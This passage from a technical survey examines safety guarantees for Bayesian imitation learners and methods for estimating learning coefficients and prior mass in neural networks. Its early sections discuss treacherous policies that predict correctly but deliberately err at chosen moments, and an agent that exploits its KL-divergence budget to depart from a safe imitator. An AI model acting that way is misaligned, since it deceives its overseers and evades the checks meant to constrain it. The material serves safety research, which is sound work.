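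The worst case can occur when the demonstrator's behavior depends on history. Suppose N policies agree with the demonstrator except that one errs at step 1, another at step 2, and so on. Each mistake eliminates only one policy, so eliminating them all takes N steps. michaelcohen (2021) discusses this case with Paul Christiano in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the online announcement of the imitation result. Cohen finds it preposterous as a description of early learning, when a typical observation rules out at least half of the leading candidates. He accepts that this phase may end, leaving policies that could predict correctly but deliberately err at chosen moments. By then, he argues, the important quantity is the ratio of the treacherous policies' weight to the correct policy's weight.

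Christiano doubts that this ratio is small. He would not be surprised if, among models that take a trillion bits to describe, the intended one took 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. The ratio would then be 2¹⁰⁰, and a number of queries proportional to it would be unworkable. For neural networks, the ratio compares the prior masses of two kinds of solution, and it could depend as much on the constant C as on λ.

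### Resetting the prior after demonstrations

Cohen and colleagues suggest making w larger by having the imitator first watch N demonstrations in a row, then using the resulting posterior as the prior for the theorems. The weight on the truth roughly doubles at a step where half the policies confidently predict the wrong action, but it hardly changes if the wrong policies err one at a time.

For a continuous model, the gain follows from the free energy formula. The mixture's penalty over n independent actions is λ ln n + C, and it has incurred λ ln N + C of this by step N. The remaining penalty is λ ln(n/N), so the equivalent weight rises from e^(−C) · n^(−λ) to (N/n)^λ. The constant C cancels, which removes one of the two unknowns in choosing α.

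But the reset helps with the exponent only if the demonstrations make up a fixed share of the imitator's lifetime. If λ = 2 and the demonstrator supplies the first tenth of the actions, the equivalent weight is 0.01 for every n. With two actions and α = w/100, S is then 4.8 × 10¹⁵, which no longer grows with n but still exceeds any realistic lifetime. With λ = 100, the demonstrator would have to supply 97.7% of all actions to keep the weight above 0.1. The reset also doesn't solve the other difficulties, since the posterior over a continuous model still gives every individual policy zero weight.

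### Using the whole mixture

The full mixture needs no rankings, grids or thresholds, and the neighbourhood mass can go directly into its regret bound. If the mixture gives total probability r at some step to actions the demonstrator never takes, its KL divergence at that step is at least r. So with λ = 2 and a million steps, a mixture that only predicts while the demonstrator acts would propose such actions at most 28 times in expectation, plus the constant.

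If the mixture itself acts, the regret bound implies only that it avoids all these actions with probability at least e^(−C) · n^(−λ), or one in a trillion if C is zero. A point weight w leaves the same gap, because dominance implies only that the probability of avoiding them is at least w. The mixture can still give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because dominance only prevents it from giving too little probability to what the demonstrator does.

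*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines how a second agent can exploit this gap. The agent maximizes a reward subject to a limit on its KL divergence from a Bayesian imitator. For a mixture over programs, the paper proves that after any event that has not occurred before, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying within a small divergence of the imitator. The divergence depends on the program lengths of the reward and the event and on one other number, but not directly on the amount of training data. The proof modifies every program in the mixture so that it switches to the high-reward policy after the event. The modified programs fit the past as well as the originals, so they keep a fixed share of the mixture's weight.

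The paper also tests the idea with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, as the imitator. The agent plays a teacher and earns reward when the student's replies have a positive tone. When its KL divergence from the imitator was limited to 20 nats over a whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, because silence drew empty replies with a neutral score. A limit of 10 nats had a similar but weaker effect. That limit allows behavior that the imitator would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and according to the paper, such silence is rarer than that in real conversations. The experiment shows that simple behavior unlike the demonstrator's can stay close to an imitator in KL divergence, but it does not test the program-length theorem.

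Vanessa Kosoy proposed another way to use total weights in the comments on michaelcohen's announcement. Her sketch covers deterministic policies with two actions. The correct policy has prior weight at least w, all harmful policies together have at most u, and the imitator discards every policy with weight below w. It acts only if the surviving weight behind one action exceeds the weight behind the other by more than u, so the harmful policies cannot decide the outcome. Otherwise, it queries. While the total surviving weight is much more than u, each query removes a large share of it. After that, each disagreement that leads to a query removes at least w, so the number of such queries is of order u/w instead of w⁻⁴.

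Christiano agreed that this settles the deterministic case, and expected the query count for stochastic demonstrators to be roughly the square of the ratio u/w. With u fixed and w = n^(−λ), the deterministic bound on queries grows as n^λ, so it becomes vacuous at λ = 1 instead of ¼. If u, the harmful mass that still fits the data, also shrank as n^(−λ′), the ratio might grow only as n^(λ−λ′). Kosoy's sketch does not cover weights that shrink with n.

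### Other guarantees that rest on a point weight

The same condition on α appears in a proposed guardrail for AI agents. Bengio and colleagues consider a learner with countably many theories of the world, each predicting how likely an action is to cause harm. They prove that if α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the top set at every step. The highest harm probability that any theory in the set predicts is then an upper bound on the true harm probability. The guardrail blocks an action if this bound is too high.

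The paper's harm bound, unlike the query bound, does not contain w, but a smaller w still requires a smaller α. That admits more theories, up to 1/α of them, and any one of them can block an action. For λ = 2, a million observations and δ = 1%, α would have to be below 10⁻¹⁴. The paper does not bound the resulting overcaution and lists this as an open problem. It also gives a weaker harm bound that multiplies each theory's predicted harm by its posterior weight and divides by δw. In this example, dividing by δw would multiply the result by 10¹⁴, and any harm bound above 1 is useless.

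An experiment shows how much α matters. An agent repeatedly chooses among the ten arms of a slot machine, which explodes if any arm's payout exceeds a threshold, and the learner has 1,024 possible theories of the rewards. With α near 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and the agent often died. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averages the theories. For a uniform prior over the 1,024 theories and δ = 1%, the theorem requires α below 10⁻⁵, and the proper α for a network would usually be far smaller.

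For independent data, the paper has a result without α: after enough observations, the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm gives an upper bound on the true harm. This result also requires the true theory to have positive weight, and the theorem does not specify how many observations are enough. For continuous families, Bengio and colleagues cite results on convergence to neighbourhoods of the truth and on a Gaussian approximation. The approximation requires a nondegenerate model, and neural networks are degenerate.

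The remedy in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* also relies on a point weight. It replaces the full mixture with the cautious imitator from the 2022 paper and again requires α to be below δw. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the cautious imitator is then within the same divergence of the demonstrator. The paper includes no test of this remedy because nobody has a practical way to approximate the top set.

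*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, built on a Bayesian posterior that favours theories with shorter descriptions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues for its safety by bounding the probability that training selects a dangerous predictor. This probability differs from the weight of one true theory, but the argument for the predictor's accuracy still involves approximating a Bayesian posterior. The paper lists doing this efficiently as an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest deriving bounds from partial explanations of the data, which might remove the need to put positive weight on a single complete model.

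## Estimating the coefficient, and tests against known values

Using λ ln n in a bound requires a value for λ, which is seldom known exactly. For most networks, researchers estimate it by moving the trained parameters at random and measuring how much the loss rises. The standard estimator, by Lau and colleagues, is a local version of a method Watanabe published in 2013.

### Deriving the estimator

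Let Lₙ(θ) be the average log loss of parameters θ on n observed actions. The tempered posterior at inverse temperature β weights each θ by its prior density φ(θ) times exp(−nβLₙ(θ)). At β = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and at β = 0 it is the prior. The tempered free energy is

F(β) = −ln ∫ exp(−nβLₙ(θ)) φ(θ) dθ.

Its derivative with respect to β is the average total loss under the tempered posterior:

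F′(β) = E_β[nLₙ(θ)].

Multiplying the loss by β has much the same effect as having nβ observations instead of n. The free energy formula therefore suggests that, near a solution θ*,

F(β) ≈ nβLₙ(θ*) + λ ln(nβ) − (m−1) ln ln(nβ) + C.

The derivative of the right side is nLₙ(θ*) + λ/β, minus a smaller term that comes from the multiplicity. Ignoring that term and equating the two derivatives gives

λ ≈ nβ · (E_β[Lₙ(θ)] − Lₙ(θ*)).

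The estimate is the average rise in loss under the tempered posterior, multiplied by nβ. If the loss rises as θ², for example, the tempered posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ). The average rise is then 1/(2nβ) and the estimate is ½, the correct value.

This argument only motivates the formula, because differentiating an approximation is not always valid. Watanabe proved that, under the technical conditions of singular learning theory, the estimator is asymptotically unbiased if β = β₀/ln n for some constant β₀.

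The usual choice is β = 1/ln n, or 0.072 for a million observations. It comes from Watanabe's method for estimating the ordinary free energy F(1). Since F(0) = 0, F(1) is the average of F′(β) over β between 0 and 1, and F′ equals that average at exactly one β. Watanabe showed that this β is close to 1/ln n, whatever the model. The average total loss at β = 1/ln n is his widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC). Subtracting nLₙ(θ*) from it and dividing by ln n gives the estimator of λ.

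β also sets the tolerance at which the estimator measures the geometry. The typical rise in loss is λ/(nβ), which for λ = 100 and a million observations is 0.0014 nats per action. The earlier example K = θ²(θ² + δ²) with δ = 0.01 has λ = ½, but at this n the estimator would return about 0.25, because the samples are too far from the solution for the δ²θ² term to have much effect. Although 0.25 is a poor estimate of λ as defined, it predicts the regret at a million actions better than ½ does.

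### Sampling near one solution

A large network has many solutions, and a sampler that moved between them would not measure a local coefficient. Lau and colleagues therefore multiply the tempered posterior by a Gaussian centered on the solution θ*, exp(−(γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²). The Gaussian also stops the sampler from drifting arbitrarily far along flat directions.

This changes the quantity that the estimator measures. If the loss rises as aθ² in some direction, that direction should add ½ to the estimate, but with the Gaussian it adds

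½ · 2nβa / (2nβa + γ).

With a million observations and γ = 1, a direction with a = 7 × 10⁻⁶ adds only half of what it should to the estimate, and shallower directions add less. Lau and colleagues show that their localized criterion matches the free energy of the model with the Gaussian included. They conjecture that the coefficient in this free energy equals the LLC under suitable conditions on γ.

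Drawing exact samples is too expensive for large networks, so they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting from θ*, each step computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data and updates the parameters by

θ ← θ − (η/2) · [nβ∇L(θ) + γ(θ − θ*)] + √η · noise,

where η is the step size and the noise is a standard normal draw for each parameter. The gradient pulls the parameters towards low loss while the noise pushes them away. Once the two are in balance, the average loss over later steps estimates E_β[Lₙ(θ)].

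The step size is the hardest setting to choose. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) works out its effect for a quadratic loss. Finite steps multiply the estimate by about 1/(1−a), where a is proportional to the step size and to the curvature. This makes the estimate 5% too high at a = 0.05 and 11% too high at a = 0.10. Steps that are too small make it too low, because the chain starts at zero excess loss and has not yet reached its equilibrium level. If the steepest direction of a network has a = 0.05, a direction 100,000 times shallower reaches only about a tenth of its equilibrium level in 50,000 steps. A single step size can therefore be too large for some directions and too small for others.

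Lau and colleagues recommend lengthening the chain until the loss stops rising and discarding the samples before that point. They warn that even a slow rise can mean the estimate is far too low. To choose the step size, they calculate the probability that the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) would have accepted each SGLD step, and aim for an average of 0.90 to 0.95. MALA is an exact sampler that rejects some proposed steps to correct numerical errors. If the chain finds parameters with a lower loss than θ*, the estimate can be negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient.

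### What the estimate leaves out

The estimator measures the slope of the free energy, so the constant C, which is the intercept, drops out. Even with a perfect sampler, the estimate would be 500 for both of the 1,000-parameter solutions described earlier, which differ only in steepness.

The multiplicity is not a separate output either, but it lowers the estimate by about (m−1)/ln(nβ). For K = θ₁²θ₂², where λ = ½ and m = 2, Cai calculates that a perfect sampler with nβ = 10,000 and a wide Gaussian would return 0.43. At a million observations, each unit of multiplicity above 1 lowers the estimate of λ ln n by about 1.2 nats. The correct penalty is lower than λ ln n by ln ln n, or 2.6 nats, for each such unit, so the bias partly compensates for leaving that term out.

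### Small models and rival estimators

The standard estimator needs the loss at the solution as a baseline. Watanabe also proposed an estimator that does without one, by comparing the average total loss at two temperatures:

λ ≈ (E_β₁[nLₙ] − E_β₂[nLₙ]) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂).

The baseline appears in both averages and cancels. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, lets the two temperatures approach each other, which turns the difference into a derivative and gives

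λ ≈ β² · Var_β(nLₙ),

where the variance is taken over the tempered posterior. The volume law explains why both the mean and the variance contain λ. If V(ε) = cε^λ, the excess loss under the tempered posterior follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ) and variance λ/(nβ)².

Imai tested these estimators on the mixture of two normal distributions when the true distribution is a single standard normal, which gives λ = 0.75. For each sample size he generated 1,000 datasets and sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more accurate method than SGLD. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the estimates.

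| Estimator | n = 50 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.835 ± 0.138 | 0.764 ± 0.139 |
| Two temperatures, β = 1/ln n and 2/ln n | 0.863 ± 0.154 | 0.777 ± 0.137 |
| Two temperatures, β = 1/ln n and 1.1/ln n | 0.841 ± 1.023 | 0.798 ± 0.887 |
| Second temperature approximated from samples at the first, 1/ln n and 2/ln n | 1.148 ± 0.151 | 1.026 ± 0.131 |

The bias of the variance estimator falls from 11% to 2%, but the standard deviation stays at about 18% of the true value. In theory, the randomness of the data causes an error of order 1/√(ln n) in a singular model, so halving that error requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand observations to a trillion. Imai suggests averaging over M independent datasets instead, which divides the variance of the estimate by M. This is easy with simulated data, but for an imitator it means collecting M sets of demonstrations.

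The variance-based estimator also needs many samples when λ is large. Under the gamma distribution, reaching a standard error of 1 at λ = 100 takes 100 independent samples with the mean-based estimator and about 20,600 with the variance-based one. Successive SGLD steps are strongly correlated, so both estimators need many more steps than independent samples.

*Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* replaces the baseline with the empirical loss Tₙ, which is the average log loss, on the training data, of the Bayes mixture under the ordinary posterior. Its estimator is (WBIC − nTₙ)/ln n. The tests used a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance (λ = 1, 500 estimates per sample size) and a mixture of two Poisson distributions whose true distribution has one component (λ = 0.75, 300 estimates per sample size). The paper reports lower bias and lower variance than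 both Watanabe's two-temperature method and the variance estimator. Its consistency proof gives the same order of error, 1/√(ln n), so it does not show faster convergence. For a neural network, the method would require samples from the ordinary posterior as well as those at β = 1/ln n.

Small batches also cause a problem for the variance estimator, because the loss at fixed parameters differs from batch to batch and the estimator multiplies this noise, along with the real variation in loss, by (nβ)². Cai corrects for this by evaluating each sampled θ on several fresh batches, measuring how much the losses vary, and subtracting the corresponding variance. The tests used two losses with λ = ½ and added artificial noise, with nβ = 10,000 and five chains of 100,000 steps for each loss.

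| Estimator | K = θ² | K = θ₁²θ₂² |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, with the exact minimum and no noise | 0.528 ± 0.006 | 0.398 ± 0.042 |
| Mean, measured from the lowest noisy loss | 11.0 ± 0.4 | 11.0 ± 0.3 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 6.83 ± 0.03 | 6.68 ± 0.09 |
| Variance, corrected | 0.576 ± 0.036 | 0.431 ± 0.096 |

Noise with a standard deviation of only 0.002 per evaluation added 6.25 to a coefficient of 0.5, even though each recorded loss averaged 64 evaluations. The correction removes nearly all of this error. The corrected estimate is still about 15% too high for the first loss, mostly because of the finite step size, and 14% too low for the second, where the multiplicity lowers the estimate.

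Cai proves that the correction is unbiased only for the variance of the noiseless loss over the parameters that the chain visited. The theorem holds whether or not the chain has converged, so it provides no evidence of convergence. On the second loss, when only the step size was changed, the corrected estimate was 0.23 at a step 50 times smaller than the chosen one and 9.4 at a step 20 times larger.

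The width of the localizing Gaussian can matter just as much. In networks partly trained to recognize handwritten digits, making the Gaussian eight times wider raised the corrected value from 65 to 840. These networks were not at a minimum, so the slope of the loss added to the variance. Cai therefore presents the result as a measurement at a stated scale, not as an estimate of λ.

### Deep linear networks

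The largest tests with known answers use deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices with no nonlinear function between them. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix could, but many different sets of matrices have the same product, so its solutions are singular. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks in 2024.

The formula simplifies when all layers have the same width H. For N layers and a target matrix of rank r,

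λ = r(2H − r)/2 + (N+1)(H − r)²/(4N),

plus a correction of at most N/16. Ten layers of width 1,000 have 10 million parameters. If the target has rank 100, λ is 317,750, compared with 5 million from parameter counting. A single layer computing the same function has a coefficient of 500,000, so the deeper network has ten times the parameters and a smaller coefficient.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) compares SGLD estimates with Aoyagi's formula, and Lau and colleagues present the same experiment. Furman and Lau generated networks with random depths, widths and weights, and gave about half of the weight matrices a random lower rank. All runs used batches of 500 and γ = 1, and the estimates used only the last tenth of each chain.

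| Approximate parameters | Networks | Observations | Step size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99 | 10⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 |
| 1 million | 99 | 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 |
| 10 million | 93 | 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 |
| 100 million | 54 | 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 |

The estimates followed the formula closely at all these sizes, although both papers show the errors only as plots. Some chains diverged and produced no estimate. The authors tuned the step size once for each row of the table, and they note that the acceptance diagnostic was low for some networks, which may indicate poor estimates.

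The results were about as good when they first trained the network and used the trained parameters as θ*, though they had worried about using the same data for training and estimation. In a regular model, the trained minimum is the better baseline. An estimate measured from the demonstrator's true parameters is too low by a fraction 1/ln n on average, or 7% at a million observations, because the true parameters fit the sample slightly worse than the best fit. The experiment could not show this difference because its training labels contained no noise, so the true parameters already had zero loss. The lack of noise also removes most of the random error that real data would cause.

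Furman and Lau ran two further checks on ReLU networks, for which no exact values were available. In a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, SGLD agreed with MALA at every dataset size from 100 to 100,000. They also rescaled adjacent layers by constants spanning eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed the same, as it should, as long as they adjusted each layer's step size to match, though in this test they knew the right adjustment in advance.

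However, Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among all solutions, while the estimator measures the coefficient at one of them. If nine of the ten layers in the example are invertible and the other has rank 100, the local coefficient is 500,000, which is 57% above the minimum. An estimate that agreed with the formula at this solution would be much too low. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out this problem and avoid it by using a result by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi that gives the exact coefficient at any solution.

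The benchmark compares five samplers on two kinds of solution. At "special" solutions, every layer has the same rank as the target, and the coefficient takes its minimum value. The networks tested at these solutions have up to about 100 million parameters. "Generic" solutions have layers of various ranks and are usually less degenerate. Their exact coefficients are slow to calculate, so the networks tested there have at most about 10,000 parameters. Each estimate comes from a single chain of 50,000 steps with a million observations.

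Every sampler reached an average error near zero at some step size, but finding that step size required knowing the true coefficient. In the 10-million-parameter networks, a significant fraction of plain SGLD chains diverged at the step sizes where the average estimate was accurate. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adapts each parameter's step size to the recent size of its gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, had less variance, and ranked networks more reliably by their true coefficients. When its step size was too large, the failure was obvious because the estimates were orders of magnitude above d/2. In a small language model, however, plain SGLD could return plausible but inconsistent values with no obvious sign of a problem.

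The direction of the error depended on both the sampler and the solution. In the smaller networks, plain SGLD underestimated the coefficient at special solutions but was accurate at generic ones. The RMSProp version and another adaptive sampler modeled on the Adam optimizer consistently overestimated it at generic solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this overestimate, so a correction measured on one network might make the estimate worse on another.

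Existing convergence theorems for Langevin sampling require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance from the solution, or impose a similar limit. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the gradient grows too fast for these theorems to apply when N is above 1. A chain that moves far enough from the solution overshoots by more at each step, and Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a theorem that Langevin sampling with a fixed step size diverges under such growth. They regard the success of local sampling in practice as an open theoretical problem.

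Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their local coefficient is always half the number of directions in which the parameters must be fixed, while in other models it can be smaller. No deep linear network has a solution like the majority vote in the Turing machine example, so the benchmark cannot show whether a sampler would estimate the coefficient of such a solution correctly.

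### From estimation error to nats

The regret bound multiplies any error in λ by ln n. For λ = 100 and a million actions, a 5% error in λ changes the bound by 5 · 13.8 = 69 nats.

| λ | λ ln n at n = 10⁶ | 1% error | 5% error | 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1,382 | 14 | 69 | 276 |
| 10,000 | 138,000 | 1,380 | 6,900 | 27,600 |
| 317,750 | 4.4 million | 44,000 | 219,000 | 878,000 |

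An error of 69 nats is modest in a limit of 1,382 nats on total prediction error. But 69 nats is also 100 bits, the gap Christiano imagined between the description lengths of an intended model and a treacherous one. We could not tell from estimates with 5% error which of two such models had more prior mass, even if their constants were equal. In Cohen and colleagues' guarantee, a 5% underestimate would make the threshold α too large by a factor of 10³⁰.

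More data doesn't necessarily make the estimated bound more accurate. In a singular model, the random error in WBIC is about U√(λ ln n / 2), where U is a random variable whose spread depends on the model. If U has a standard deviation of 1, the error has a standard deviation of about 26 nats for λ = 100 and a million observations. The error in the estimate of λ shrinks as 1/√(ln n), but the bound multiplies λ by ln n, so the resulting error in the bound grows as √(ln n).

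### Is there a one-sided guarantee?

An estimate of λ that is too high only loosens a safety bound, but one that is too low makes the bound false. The bound therefore requires an upper limit on λ that holds with a stated probability at the actual n.

None of these estimators provides one. Their consistency theorems describe what happens as n grows and assume exact samples from the tempered posterior. Imai also proves that the error of his estimator is asymptotically normal, so one could estimate the variance from repeated datasets and compute an approximate upper confidence limit. That limit would not account for bias at finite n or, with SGLD, for sampling error.

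Several of the known errors also make the estimate too low, which is the dangerous direction. They arise when the chain has not reached equilibrium, the localizing Gaussian is tight, or the multiplicity is above 1. Running several chains would not expose an error that all of them share. Large steps raise the estimate, but no theorem shows that this outweighs the other errors.

Two exact upper bounds on λ are d/2 and the bound from the smallest network that computes the same function. A third comes from counting the directions along which the parameters can move without changing the policy. If a smooth k-dimensional surface of solutions passes through θ*, then λ is at most (d − k)/2. An attention head of width 64 in a transformer of width 512 has 131,072 parameters, and its matrix symmetries provide 8,192 such directions if its matrices have full rank. This lowers the bound from 65,536 to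 61,440, or about 6%. Finding more directions requires knowing more about the particular solution.

Even an exact λ would not give a one-sided bound on regret, because C would still be unknown. Tempering can recover C in principle. F(1) is the integral of F′(β) from 0 to 1. Since F′ falls as β rises, a left-endpoint sum over that interval gives an upper bound on the free energy, including the constant and the multiplicity. This requires accurate sampling at every temperature, down to β = 0, where the samples must cover the whole prior, which a chain confined to one solution cannot do.

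The resolvability bound can be used without the sampler, because it holds for any distribution ρ over the parameters, including a Gaussian around the trained network, from which independent samples are easy to draw. If the log loss has a known upper limit, standard inequalities give a confidence limit on the average loss under ρ, and the KL divergence from a Gaussian prior has an exact formula. This bound is looser, since a simple Gaussian cannot match the shape of curved sets of solutions. With a standard normal prior and a standard deviation of 0.01 in every direction, the divergence alone is at least 4.1 nats per parameter, or 4.1 million nats for a network with a million parameters.

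## Measuring prior mass directly instead of its exponent

For a given number of actions n, the neighbourhood-mass bound needs V(ε) at only one tolerance ε, which we are free to choose. The coefficient λ doesn't determine V(ε), because it leaves out the constant C, which a direct estimate of V(ε) includes. If that estimate is too low, ln(1/V(ε)) is too high and the regret bound is looser but still true, whereas an estimate that is too high may make the bound false. We can therefore safely leave out part of the mass, as Feder and colleagues do in *The Universality Lens* by analyzing only the region around one solution.

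### Volume from random rays

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) measures the region around one trained network, called the anchor. The method picks a random direction from the anchor and uses binary search to find the distance r at which the average KL divergence from the anchor's predictions reaches ε. The region is a star domain, containing every point that a straight line from the anchor can reach while the divergence stays below ε.

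In d dimensions, a ball of radius r has volume B · rᵈ, where B is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The volume of the star domain is B times the average of rᵈ over all directions, where r is now the distance to the boundary in each direction. To get a prior probability instead of a volume, Scherlis and Belrose integrate the Gaussian distribution used to initialize the network along each ray. This also keeps the answer finite. In their network for recognizing handwritten digits, for example, some pixels were never used in the held-out images, so the weights on those pixels could grow without limit and not change any measured prediction.

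The average over random rays is an unbiased estimate, but it is almost always far too low because a few very long rays account for most of the volume. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with 500 semi-axes of length 1 and 500 of length 0.01. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 0.1, but nearly every random direction has a large component along the short axes, so a typical ray ends at a distance of 0.014. The estimate from such a ray is too low by a factor of about 10⁸⁵⁰, and a few thousand more rays would make little difference.

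Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error with importance sampling. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P, which makes flat directions more likely, and divide the ray's contribution by |Pu|ᵈ to keep the estimate unbiased. If P matched the axes of the ellipsoid exactly, every ray would give the correct volume. For large networks, they build P from the average squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already stores. In their smallest network, this P worked about as well as one built from the diagonal of the matrix of second derivatives. To their surprise, using the full matrix was hardly better than using no correction.

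### The networks and their probabilities

The method was tested on a digit classifier with 4,810 parameters, a ConvNeXt image classifier with 3.4 million, and Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million. The tolerance was usually 0.01 nats, averaged over held-out data. For Pythia, the data were 20 text sequences totaling 10,926 tokens.

The estimated probability of drawing a network within 0.01 nats of the trained Pythia from its initialization distribution is 1 in 10^360,000,000. This makes ln(1/V) in the regret bound about 830 million nats, or 27 nats per parameter. If Pythia itself were the demonstrator and the imitator observed 100 billion tokens, nε would add another billion nats, and the bound would come to only 0.018 nats per token.

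The estimate may still be much too low. Writing the 31 million parameters as 32-bit numbers takes only 688 million nats, so a uniform prior over 32-bit settings would give this exact setting more mass than the estimate gives its whole neighbourhood under the Gaussian prior. Some of the difference could be real, since a Gaussian gives little probability to weights that training has moved far from zero. The rest would be mass that the rays missed. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

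To compare good and bad generalization, they trained a second ConvNeXt with an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate "poison" set of images. This network still had a low training loss but did worse on new images. At the end of training, its estimated mass was smaller than the normal network's, with or without importance sampling. The difference also appeared when they measured KL divergence only on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger mass. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when its validation and poison losses diverged sharply. Pythia's mass fell throughout training, quickly at first and then more smoothly.

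These masses are for a demonstrator that behaves exactly like the anchor. For human writers, the bound depends on the mass of parameters whose predictions are close to the writers' probabilities, and a network close to Pythia may not be among them. Scherlis and Belrose also define a version based on the loss on real data, which would fit this case better, but they chose KL divergence for their experiments because it gives more compact regions.

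### A guarantee in the safe direction

Unlike the estimators of λ, the ray method has a finite-sample bound on its error, and the bound covers overestimates of the mass, which are the errors that matter for safety. Since the estimate is never negative and is correct on average, Markov's inequality implies that it is 100 or more times the true mass with probability at most 1%. Adding ln 100 = 4.6 nats to the estimated ln(1/V) therefore gives an upper bound on the true value with 99% confidence. Scherlis and Belrose tuned the matrix P to produce the largest estimate, which slightly weakens this guarantee. If they had taken the largest of 20 estimates, adding a further ln 20 = 3.0 nats would restore the 99% confidence.

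The guarantee assumes that the method measures the divergence and the radii correctly. A binary search can step over a stretch of the ray where the divergence rises above ε and falls again, and so count parameters that should be excluded. The held-out data can also be too small. A sample of 10,926 misses at least 39,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so parameters that matter only for those tokens appear free to vary. Both errors make the estimated mass too large. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, rounding error made the search fail for ConvNeXt, and the estimate for the poisoned network dropped suddenly.

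### Why Scherlis and Belrose prefer mass to the LLC

They want to compare unrelated solutions, such as the normal and poisoned networks, and the exponent alone is not enough for that. They also want the mass at every tolerance, not only in the limit as ε goes to zero. The KL divergence from the anchor is always lowest at the anchor, so they can measure a network mid-training without the extra Gaussian that holds an SGLD chain near the solution. A few rays give a reasonable estimate, whereas SGLD chains can need many passes over the data to settle.

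One of their results seems to conflict with work on the LLC. When they varied the tolerance ε for Pythia, the estimated mass scaled roughly as ε^(d/2), as it would in a regular model, but measured LLCs are below d/2. They suggest that KL divergence may be less singular than the training loss, or that the Gaussian prior may hide the flat directions.

The ray method itself could also produce this result. If the divergence grows as r² along a ray, then r is proportional to √ε and rᵈ to ε^(d/2), whatever the shape of the region. In the earlier example of K = θ₁² on a square, the true mass is √ε. At ε = 0.0001, only about one ray in 160 points closely enough along the flat line to reach the edge. If no sampled ray does, lowering ε by a factor of 100 lowers the estimate by a factor of 100, although the true mass falls by a factor of only 10. The measured slope is therefore weak evidence about λ.

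### The probability of a whole function

If a network outputs decisions instead of probabilities and has finitely many possible inputs, it can compute only finitely many functions. Each function can then have a positive prior weight, namely the probability that a randomly initialized network computes it. For a demonstrator that follows such a function, the original ln(1/w) bound applies with no ln n term.

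*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) estimated these weights by drawing random parameters and counting how often each function appeared. The network had seven binary inputs and one binary output, so there were 2¹²⁸ possible functions. In 10 billion draws, the r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is ln(2¹²⁸). The most common function therefore has ln(1/w) = 4.5 nats. If the same rule holds for all functions, the rarest has 93 nats, and the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of this range is extrapolation, because 10 billion draws are too few to measure weights much below one in 10 billion, or 23 nats. The common functions all had short descriptions under a standard compression method.

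The width of the prior can change these weights a great deal. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied the same seven-input problem with ten-layer tanh networks. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 1, the distribution over functions resembled that of ReLU networks. At a standard deviation of 8, they estimate that the simplest functions were 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. The trained networks with wide initial weights also generalized much worse on simple targets. In a continuous model, such a change would not affect the learning coefficient. According to *Neural Redshift* (2024), the architecture matters too, because random networks are biased towards a level of complexity that depends on the architecture and need not be low.

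Counting draws doesn't work for thousands of images because no set of labels comes up twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead work in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where a network's outputs on any fixed set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The architecture and the prior variances determine the covariances. The probability of a set of binary labels is then the probability that the Gaussian outputs have the matching signs. On ten images of handwritten digits, the probabilities computed this way agreed very well with counts from 10 million random networks with two hidden layers of 784 units.

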